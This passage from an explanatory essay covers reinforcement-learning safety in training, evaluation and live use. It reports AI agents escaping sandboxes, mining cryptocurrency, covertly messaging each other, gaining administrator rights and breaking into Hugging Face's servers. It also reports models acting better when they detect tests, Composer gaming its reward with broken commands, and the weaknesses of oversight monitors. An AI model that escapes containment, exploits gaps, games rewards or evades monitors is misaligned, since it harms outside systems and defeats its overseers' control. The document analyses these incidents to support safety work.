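The rule assumes that the trials resemble use and that the evaluator can recognise a failure. Ten thousand episodes without a failure on the first lava map put no upper limit on the failure rate on the second. Any number of conversations with GPT-4o could have counted as failure-free if nobody was checking for sycophancy. Leike and colleagues similarly note that their own tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

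Random trials are also a slow way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed searching for them instead. Because a good final policy provides very few failures to learn from, they trained a network to predict failures using records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. The evaluator uses these predictions to pick starting situations in which the final policy is likely to fail.

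Picking dangerous situations on purpose would exaggerate the failure rate, so the method gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in ordinary use / probability that the search picks it

Suppose a warehouse robot fails only in one kind of crowded aisle. Such aisles come up in 1 episode in 10,000, and the robot fails in them one time in ten. Its true failure rate is therefore 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 random trials would probably include no failures. If the search uses such aisles in half of its trials, 1,000 trials contain about 500 of them and about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by how often such aisles come up in normal use divided by how often they come up in the search, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 trials gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

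Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task. It found failures and estimated their rate many times faster than random trials, which sometimes missed every failure even with as much computing power as training had used. The search works best if the final policy fails in the same kinds of situation as earlier policies did. It could miss a new kind of failure, such as the Road Runner agent's trick in the corner of the screen. The evaluator also learns from accidents in training, so if a filter had prevented them all, the evaluator would have to learn from the filter's interventions instead.

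More recent work tries to improve the policy and the bound together. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use 1,000 runs of a trained policy to calculate lower and upper bounds on its probability of breaking a safety rule. They also draw two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one generous, and the states between them are considered doubtful. They then train the agent further from starting points that are likely to lead to these doubtful states, and calculate the bounds again.

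For a simulated four-legged robot, the first bounds were 11 and 41 per cent. After the targeted training they were 9 and 18 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary training gave 20 and 45 per cent. The targeted training made the estimate much more precise, but a policy that may break its safety rule in almost one run in five is far from safe. The calculation also assumes that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. This assumption failed in the lava test, although Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial".

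The assumption can also fail because the policy may behave differently when it is being tested. Leike and colleagues built a grid with a forbidden shortcut. The agent lost 30 points for taking it only if a supervisor was present, and it could observe whether one was. Both of their algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Current language models often recognise evaluations, sometimes mentioning this in their written reasoning, and researchers have found that some behave better when they do. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a million clean trials are no better evidence of safety than a thousand, because all of them lack the condition that leads to harm. Developers therefore try to make tests harder to distinguish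 from real use, and some examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed a test. A model may also do harm if it mistakes real systems for a simulation and attacks them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

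## Does training in a simulator or sandbox remove the danger?

Without an internet connection, the Claude models could not have broken into real systems. If an agent trains without one, its mistakes harm nobody, and only the final policy can do harm. On this view, methods that limit harm during training are unnecessary. The designer can let a simulated robot crash a million times and put all the effort into making the final policy safe.

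Training in a simulator or sandbox removes the danger only if three conditions hold. The agent's actions must have no effects outside the training environment. The environment must be realistic enough that a policy that is safe in it is also safe in the real world. And the agent must not need to learn anything that it can learn only in the real world.

How easily an environment meets these conditions depends on how it works. A simulator calculates the effects of each action, so when a simulated robot hits a wall, a program changes a few numbers. This makes physics simulators easy to seal, but they are hard to make faithful. A sandbox runs the agent's commands on a real computer, with restrictions on what they can reach, so it is more realistic but much harder to seal.

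### The gap between simulator and reality

An error in a single physical quantity can make a safe policy dangerous. A warehouse robot moving at speed v needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction between wheels and floor and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the simulator sets μ to 0.6. At 2 metres per second the robot stops within 0.34 metres, so a policy that brakes 0.40 metres before an obstacle never hits anything in training. If the real floor has a μ of 0.4, the robot needs 0.51 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second.

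Small errors can also add up over an episode. Suppose that at every step the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most ε, measured as the largest difference for any event. Then for an episode of T steps,

P(accident in reality) ≤ P(accident in the simulator) + T × ε

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a policy with no accidents in the simulator could still have one in up to 10 per cent of real episodes. With 1,000 steps the bound guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and most differences between a simulator and reality cause no accidents. But the designer can't estimate ε without measurements from the real machine.

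Domain randomisation, mentioned earlier for maps, can also vary friction, weight and sensor delay from one episode to the next, so the simulator doesn't have to be exact. The policy then has to do well on average over all these settings:

maximise the average of J_R(π, ξ) over random settings ξ

If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.3 and 0.8, a robot that brakes 0.68 metres before an obstacle is safe on every simulated floor. Braking this early loses some time on floors with good grip, but a policy with memory can estimate the friction from the robot's past motion and brake later where that is safe.

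Training maximises average reward, so it can still favour a policy that fails on the slipperiest floors. If all values of μ in the range are equally likely, braking at 0.51 metres is safe on 80 per cent of floors, and the time saved may outweigh the penalty for collisions on the rest. The designer could prevent this by limiting collisions on the slipperiest floors, but that would not help with conditions outside the range, such as a wet floor with a μ of 0.2, where the robot would need 1.02 metres to stop.

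Policies trained in a simulator can nevertheless work very well in the real world. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation and raced it against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent's drone and four followed a collision with a gate. Learning by trial and error in simulation damaged no drones, but the final policy still lost almost a third of its real races after collisions.

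Swift also needed some real-world experience, so the researchers recorded real flights and used the data to correct the simulator's errors in how the drone moved and how well it could judge its position. A short recording is a small exception to the third premise, and is far safer than having a real drone learn to race through repeated crashes. The exception would be much larger for the cooling plant that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described, because the plant is too complex to simulate well.

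### Learning from recorded data

Where there is no good simulator, an agent can learn from records of what an earlier controller did, as the recommender systems described earlier do. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Training causes no harm beyond any the earlier controller caused, but the agent first acts in the real world after training, when it can no longer learn from the result.

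The standard Q-learning target makes this dangerous, because the highest estimate may belong to an action that the records don't contain. Suppose the old controller never drove faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the new network extrapolates that driving at 3 metres per second would double the reward. An agent learning by trial and error would drive at that speed, crash and lower its estimate. The offline agent can't try the action and correct its estimate, and each update passes the mistaken value back to earlier states.

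Even when the network's errors are unbiased, the agent tends to overrate the action it picks, because it picks the one with the highest estimate. If ten untried actions are each worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the agent will pick the action it has overrated the most, and that action's estimate will be about 13 on average.

Researchers therefore train offline agents to give low value estimates to actions missing from the records. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimates of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The final policy then stays closer to what the old controller did. It may keep the old controller's faults, and it can miss improvements, as the most cautious recommender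 system did.

The records are also a poor test of the final policy. Suppose that policy always picks one action in each state, and the old controller picked the same action 90 per cent of the time. The chance that a recorded episode of 100 steps matches the new policy throughout is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a set of 10,000 episodes would probably not include a single full match. Evaluators can combine shorter stretches with a model of the environment, but the estimate then depends on the model. The designer will usually need live trials before release, so offline learning postpones and reduces real-world risk but does not remove it.

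### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Language-model agents that write software usually train in sandboxes, because they learn by running real code. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such agent, ROME, acted outside its sandbox during reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

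The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall and training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, opening a connection to an outside computer and using graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* reports that the agent had not been told to do any of this and didn't need to do it to complete its tasks.

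There had been no sign of the mining in the training curves. Such curves normally plot the agent's reward, and mining may not change the score on a programming task. As with the robot that blocks a fire exit, nobody had defined a cost for this harm. The firewall detected the mining because its rules did not depend on the task.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, calling it a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely while optimising its reward. Their account shows that an agent can do this without being prompted to. But they don't report how often it happens or compare the agent with the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training made the behaviour more likely.

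Afterwards the team built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job where changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. They paired these tasks with example solutions that avoided the unsafe step, for use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that they also tightened the restrictions on the model.

A sandbox for training has to be far more reliable than one for occasional use, because the agent runs so many episodes. If the agent escapes in one of every million episodes, a run of ten million will have about ten escapes, assuming the rate stays constant. But if escaping helps the agent earn reward, the training updates make further attempts more likely.

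### The Hugging Face incident

This seems to have happened in OpenAI's training runs in 2026. In May and June, the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the training environments didn't give agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to get online and to communicate.

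Some of the trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried and failed to break into an internal service. On 12 May, an agent in another run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents soon began to exchange information this way, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet.

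Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that contributed to its main research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without authorisation increasingly often as the run went on.

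A leak during training can therefore cause damage at the time, and if the agent earns reward by using it, the final policy also becomes more likely to look for similar leaks elsewhere. Repairing the leak doesn't remove this tendency if the designer keeps the trained model.

In July, OpenAI tested the research model and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck began to search for the answers outside their sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded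 four private code repositories.

This harm happened during evaluation, so it belongs in neither of the two sums for harm in training and harm in use. If a developer runs M test episodes, the full account needs a third term:

Harm in evaluation = M × J_C^eval(π)

This term may not be small, even though tests are short and supervised. When developers test for dangerous abilities, they may switch off safeguards to measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym.

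OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed their access, repaired the affected service, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response didn't yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, and it stopped all training of the research model on 25 July.

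OpenAI already used programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during many training runs, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of the programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Pauses and the cost of monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The announcement attributes the new safeguards to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking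 abilities. However, the company told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident.

The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger programs, which review the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This estimate excludes the computation that updates the network's weights, so the total computation for a training run rises by less than 20 per cent.

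A monitor usually acts later than a safety filter. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour. This is far better than the weeks that passed in May and June, but while monitoring can shorten a violation, it can't undo what the agent has already done.

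Containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet and sent queries to a public chatbot while working on a search task. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the August measures were insufficient, and OpenAI admitted a gap in its network controls. A few queries to a chatbot are much less serious than a break-in, but one incident is too little evidence that the measures had some effect. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

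Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The models now search a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). To test the new environment, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to break out of it. The models found ways to escape from the virtual machines used as sandboxes and to pass signals between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws it could and added monitoring for the signals. It reported that the models had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

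This is a sensible test because the attackers are about as capable as the models the sandbox has to contain. But its result applies only to the models that took part, and training is meant to produce more capable ones. Outside checks have limits too. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

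Other developers had similar problems. In August, Anthropic held that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These events weaken the claim that its guardrails were enough, but they don't show that Anthropic should have paused training, since they occurred in evaluations and internal use.

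### Faulty equipment or agents that exploit any gap

One explanation for these incidents is that developers built their test environments badly. OpenAI set impossible tasks by accident, and the escape in September involved a configuration error. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system, and Meta blamed a similar mistake by an outside testing company. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. OpenAI reports that the institute named unclear instructions as a possible cause, because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access. If this explanation is right, the remedy is careful engineering and clearer instructions.

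The other explanation is that training has produced agents that exploit any gap they find. ROME didn't need the internal network for its tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead anyway. In an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the slowdown in training to unreleased models that showed "various degrees of misalignment".

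OpenAI's measurements suggest that both explanations are partly right. Faulty settings alone don't explain why agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. But the agents' behaviour depended heavily on test conditions. When OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. In the original incident, some agents read the messages about the break-in and refused to take part.

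An escape requires both an attempt and a gap, so roughly

expected escapes = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Better sandboxes make each attempt less likely to succeed, but more capable agents raise the odds again. Developers therefore also need to reduce the number of attempts, which monitoring alone doesn't do. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company tends to confuse treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The objection is fair with regard to the trained policy, but a monitor that stops an agent in time still protects the people whose systems it might attack.

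### What a tighter seal costs

Making a training environment more realistic tends to make it harder to isolate, because each real component added might contain a flaw. But programmers install software packages, read documentation and use online services, so an agent that trains without them learns a different job. *Let It Flow* warns that even a mismatch in how the training and deployment software manage an agent's earlier messages can significantly reduce its performance in use. The team therefore ran the deployment software itself during training.

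Sealing an environment can also create impossible tasks like the spreadsheet task that led to trouble in May, which needed internet access the environment didn't have. If a developer disconnects an environment without removing the tasks that depend on the connection, more agents will get stuck, and some will look for a way out. The developer has to recheck every task after each new restriction, which is difficult in runs with many tasks. OpenAI hasn't achieved complete isolation either because, as Constantin notes, its tests still need some outside links to run and to let staff observe them.

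A stored copy of the web lets an agent practise reading and searching, but not dealing with anything that responds, such as a booking system or a person answering a message. Developers can simulate some of these, but the simulations have the same problem as the warehouse robot's floor. An agent trained only on copies first uses live websites after training. To find out how it behaves there, the developer has to give it some access to real sites before release, under close supervision and with permission to take only reversible actions.

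## Agents that go on learning in use

Some developers keep training an agent on its everyday work after release. In the general pattern, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described in 2019, developers train the first policy on records from an old controller, the second on records of the first policy at work, and so on. Each version is therefore a final policy that people use while it also produces the training data for the next version.

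The separate sums for harm in training and harm in use then merge into one:

Total harm = n₁ × J_C^use(π₁) + n₂ × J_C^use(π₂) + …

Here n_k is the number of times people use version k. The sum keeps gaining terms until the developer stops training. A method that guarantees safety only at convergence, as Lagrangian methods do, therefore gives no guarantee for the versions people have used so far.

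### A code editor that learns from its users

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The code changes only if the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains this model on users' reactions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

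0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25 per cent.

Tab learns by the second family of methods described at the start, which raises the probability of actions that brought high reward. The direction of the update is the average of

reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)

where the second factor is the change in weights that makes the suggestion more likely. The average has to cover suggestions from the current policy. As soon as an update changes the policy, the old suggestions no longer qualify, and the company has to release the new version to collect fresh ones. Deployment is thus a step in the training algorithm. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each version serves at least 25 million requests before the next replaces it.

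The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. It therefore got about as many acceptances from the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all the suggestions it dropped were ones users would have rejected.

Errors affect the programmers who use the tool. A bad suggestion distracts them briefly if they notice that it is bad. If they don't notice and accept a suggestion with a hidden bug, it gets the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one. Jackson and his co-workers mention no test between an update and its release. Omitting one is defensible for a tool like this, because a faulty version lasts only about two hours and a person checks every edit. But twelve versions a day make 4,380 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious new fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year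 would be about 99 per cent.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, so it can do more damage. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, and that Cursor releases a new version only if it does not perform significantly worse on a set of tests. Cursor trains on live use because a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer's behaviour. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

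Composer also learned two ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. If success scores 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success averages −0.6, while a discarded example counts as 0, so a broken command scores better than an honest attempt. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward.

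Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is a bigger risk in live training but easier to detect, because real users complain, whereas in a simulator a cheating model just gets a higher score. The argument is persuasive for failures that annoy users, but much weaker for failures they like, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed, or for harm to other people.

Tests before each release can also miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before it. A loss of 1 per cent per version could pass as noise, but over five days and 24 versions it would add up to about 21 per cent. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

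### Robots that practise at work

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains robots in much larger and slower steps. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It first learns by copying people. According to the company's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), this isn't enough because a small slip, such as a misplaced gripper, puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its examples, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. To learn how to recover, the robot needs data from its own attempts.

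*π∗0.6*, the accompanying paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes the training method, Recap. The robot attempts a task such as folding laundry or making espresso, and people judge whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. Every step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second network learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from success. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled positive if it improved on that estimate by more than a set amount and negative if it did not. The operator's corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot is in use, its software requests only positive actions from the policy.

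Recap changes the policy only between batches. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two batches of 300 attempts, without corrections, raised the number of successes per hour by 50 per cent. For assembling boxes, each batch had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Successes per hour fell after the first batch and doubled after the second, while the share of successful attempts rose both times. A manager's decision to release the first update would therefore have depended on whether they judged it by speed or reliability. Because Recap collects each batch with the latest policy, a factory that relied on these robots would have had to accept slower work for a time to get the later gain.

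The errors in these tasks are mostly minor, such as spilled coffee or a badly folded shirt, and the operator can prevent some of the worse ones. However, Recap keeps no separate record of harm, so harm affects training only if the people judging the attempt treat it as a failure or if it slows the robot down. The pause between batches leaves time to test a new version before anyone depends on it. Amin and colleagues also start each round of training from the original pretrained network instead of the latest version, and they found this useful for avoiding drift.

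Physical Intelligence has published an account by a company whose warehouse robots use its models to pack real customer orders. When a robot has trouble, a person steps in, which both gets the order right and produces data for the next model.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think learning in use should become the normal way to train AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that models trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of good human data is running out. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data that improve as it does. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

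Silver and Sutton also argue that interacting with the world corrects errors an agent inherits from human data. An agent trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. People gave up such ideas by testing predictions, and an agent would have to do the same. They therefore want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

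They acknowledge two safety risks in particular. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They set three benefits against these risks.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for example when hardware fails, and can detect that its behaviour distresses people. A fixed policy can't update its weights in response. But a learning agent often adapts only after its first mistake, as it does in training.

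The reward can also change with experience. Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines signals from the world into a reward and adjusts the combination based on user feedback. An agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward when people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the plan won't work because agents exploit flaws in their reward and learn goals that differ from it. User feedback is also a reward that an agent can exploit, for instance by hiding whatever would worry the user.

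Cursor's experience gives some support to each side. Live training twice taught Composer to cheat, and the company corrected the reward each time. It could do so because its staff noticed the problem, the damage was small and the agent had no means of resisting the change. Silver and Sutton's argument depends on all three conditions also holding for much more powerful agents. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

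Their third benefit is that physical experience takes time, which may slow down AI that improves itself. For example, a new drug needs trials on people, however clever its designer. The need for physical experience slows robots that take hundreds of attempts per update, but it has little effect on agents that learn by writing software or proofs.

### Exploration by a policy that no longer changes

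An agent can also find things out by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries another fix is exploring, even if nobody trains it again. Silver and Sutton count this as learning too, because their definition of reinforcement learning includes adapting to feedback without changing weights.

Ordinary training produces such behaviour because the return sums the rewards from the whole episode. Suppose a machine has two buttons. In each episode, one of them, chosen with equal probability, gives a reward of 1 per press and the other gives nothing, and the agent has ten presses. A policy that always presses the left button earns 5 on average. A policy that tries the left button once and switches if it gives nothing earns 10 or 9, for an average of 9.5. Training favours the second policy, which still tests a button in each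 episode after the designer has frozen the network and switched off all random actions.

If an episode lasted only one press, the test would not benefit the policy, because its result could help only in later episodes, which this episode's return doesn't include. Exploration for the sake of later episodes therefore normally has to come from the training algorithm, for instance from ε-greedy's random moves. In the long streams that Silver and Sutton propose, there may be no later episodes, so the policy could increase its own return by trying things now that help months later.

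The two kinds of exploration need different safety measures. Setting ε to zero stops the random actions but not the policy's own experiments. Harm from those experiments must still be counted, even if safety is defined only for the version without random actions. A cost limit during training can discourage harmful experiments, provided that they cause harm in training and the cost function includes that harm.

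A policy trained with resets can learn to experiment too freely. Suppose the first press has a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the machine and ending the episode with nothing. The testing policy still earns 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the machine alone. A wreck in training loses at most ten points because the next episode starts with a new machine, but in use the owner has to buy a replacement.

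A policy's experiments also serve whatever goal it has learned. A CoinRun agent that has learned to reach the end of the level would look for a way there, even if the designer wanted it to look for the coin. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were likewise looking for the answers to a test. No training algorithm was choosing random actions for them, so methods that make the training algorithm explore more carefully would not have stopped them at that point.

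### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have had to decide when a model under development becomes a product. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

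Once a product is on the market, further training doesn't bring the exemption back. Tab's users are customers, even though their keystrokes train the next version. If a high-risk system, such as some used in hiring or medicine, keeps learning after release, the Act requires its developers to limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become its future inputs. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rule is practical because developers could not repeat a full assessment every two hours, but it is hard to apply to unplanned behaviour like Composer's broken commands.

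In the incidents of 2026, agents did real damage while their developers were still testing them. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), the first requests for information to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

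Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act plainly doesn't apply to development and testing. In remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU won't enforce the Act during testing but can intervene when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

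The Commission had earlier described the duties more broadly, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must manage risks from the start of the main pretraining run until the model is retired. The two statements could both be true if the duties apply before release, but only to models that later reach the market. Research models that a company never intends to release would then not be covered, including one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

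Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on whether the EU AI Act covers models still in testing, because it is product legislation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a case for applying the Act once a company deploys a system internally. That reading would cover an agent that writes code for its own developer, but arguably not one still in training. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that this duty may not cover future incidents.

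The EU may soon answer these questions. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that breaks into another company's servers, because the damage is the same whether or not the developer has begun to sell the agent.

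California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends less than EU law on whether a model has been released. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of these assessments. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company could fall well short of that, so the main difficulty is the size of the harm rather than its timing, as in the EU.

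### Training and use as roles

Tab's training and use go on at the same time, so a definition based on dates cannot separate them. It is better to classify each action by how its result is used. An action has a training role if its result goes into an update of the policy's weights, and a use role if somebody relies on its result for the task. An action can have both roles or neither.

| Action | Updates the weights | Somebody relies on it |
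|---|---|---|
| A simulated robot hits a wall while learning | Yes | No |
| Tab suggests an edit to a programmer | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen coding agent tries a fix for a customer | No | Yes |
| An agent attempts a task in a test before release | No | No |

Safety during training then concerns the harm from all actions with a training role, and safety in use concerns the harm from all actions with a use role. A bad suggestion from Tab counts towards both, but a total of the harm should include it only once. The frozen coding agent's experiments count as use, even if it learns a lot from them within the task. Harm from actions with neither role, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, falls under the separate term for evaluation.

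A company can also train on an action long after it happened, by adding old records to a new training set. If a robot packs the wrong medicine, the customer receives it before anyone decides whether to train on the recording, so any limit on harm has to apply when the robot packs the box.
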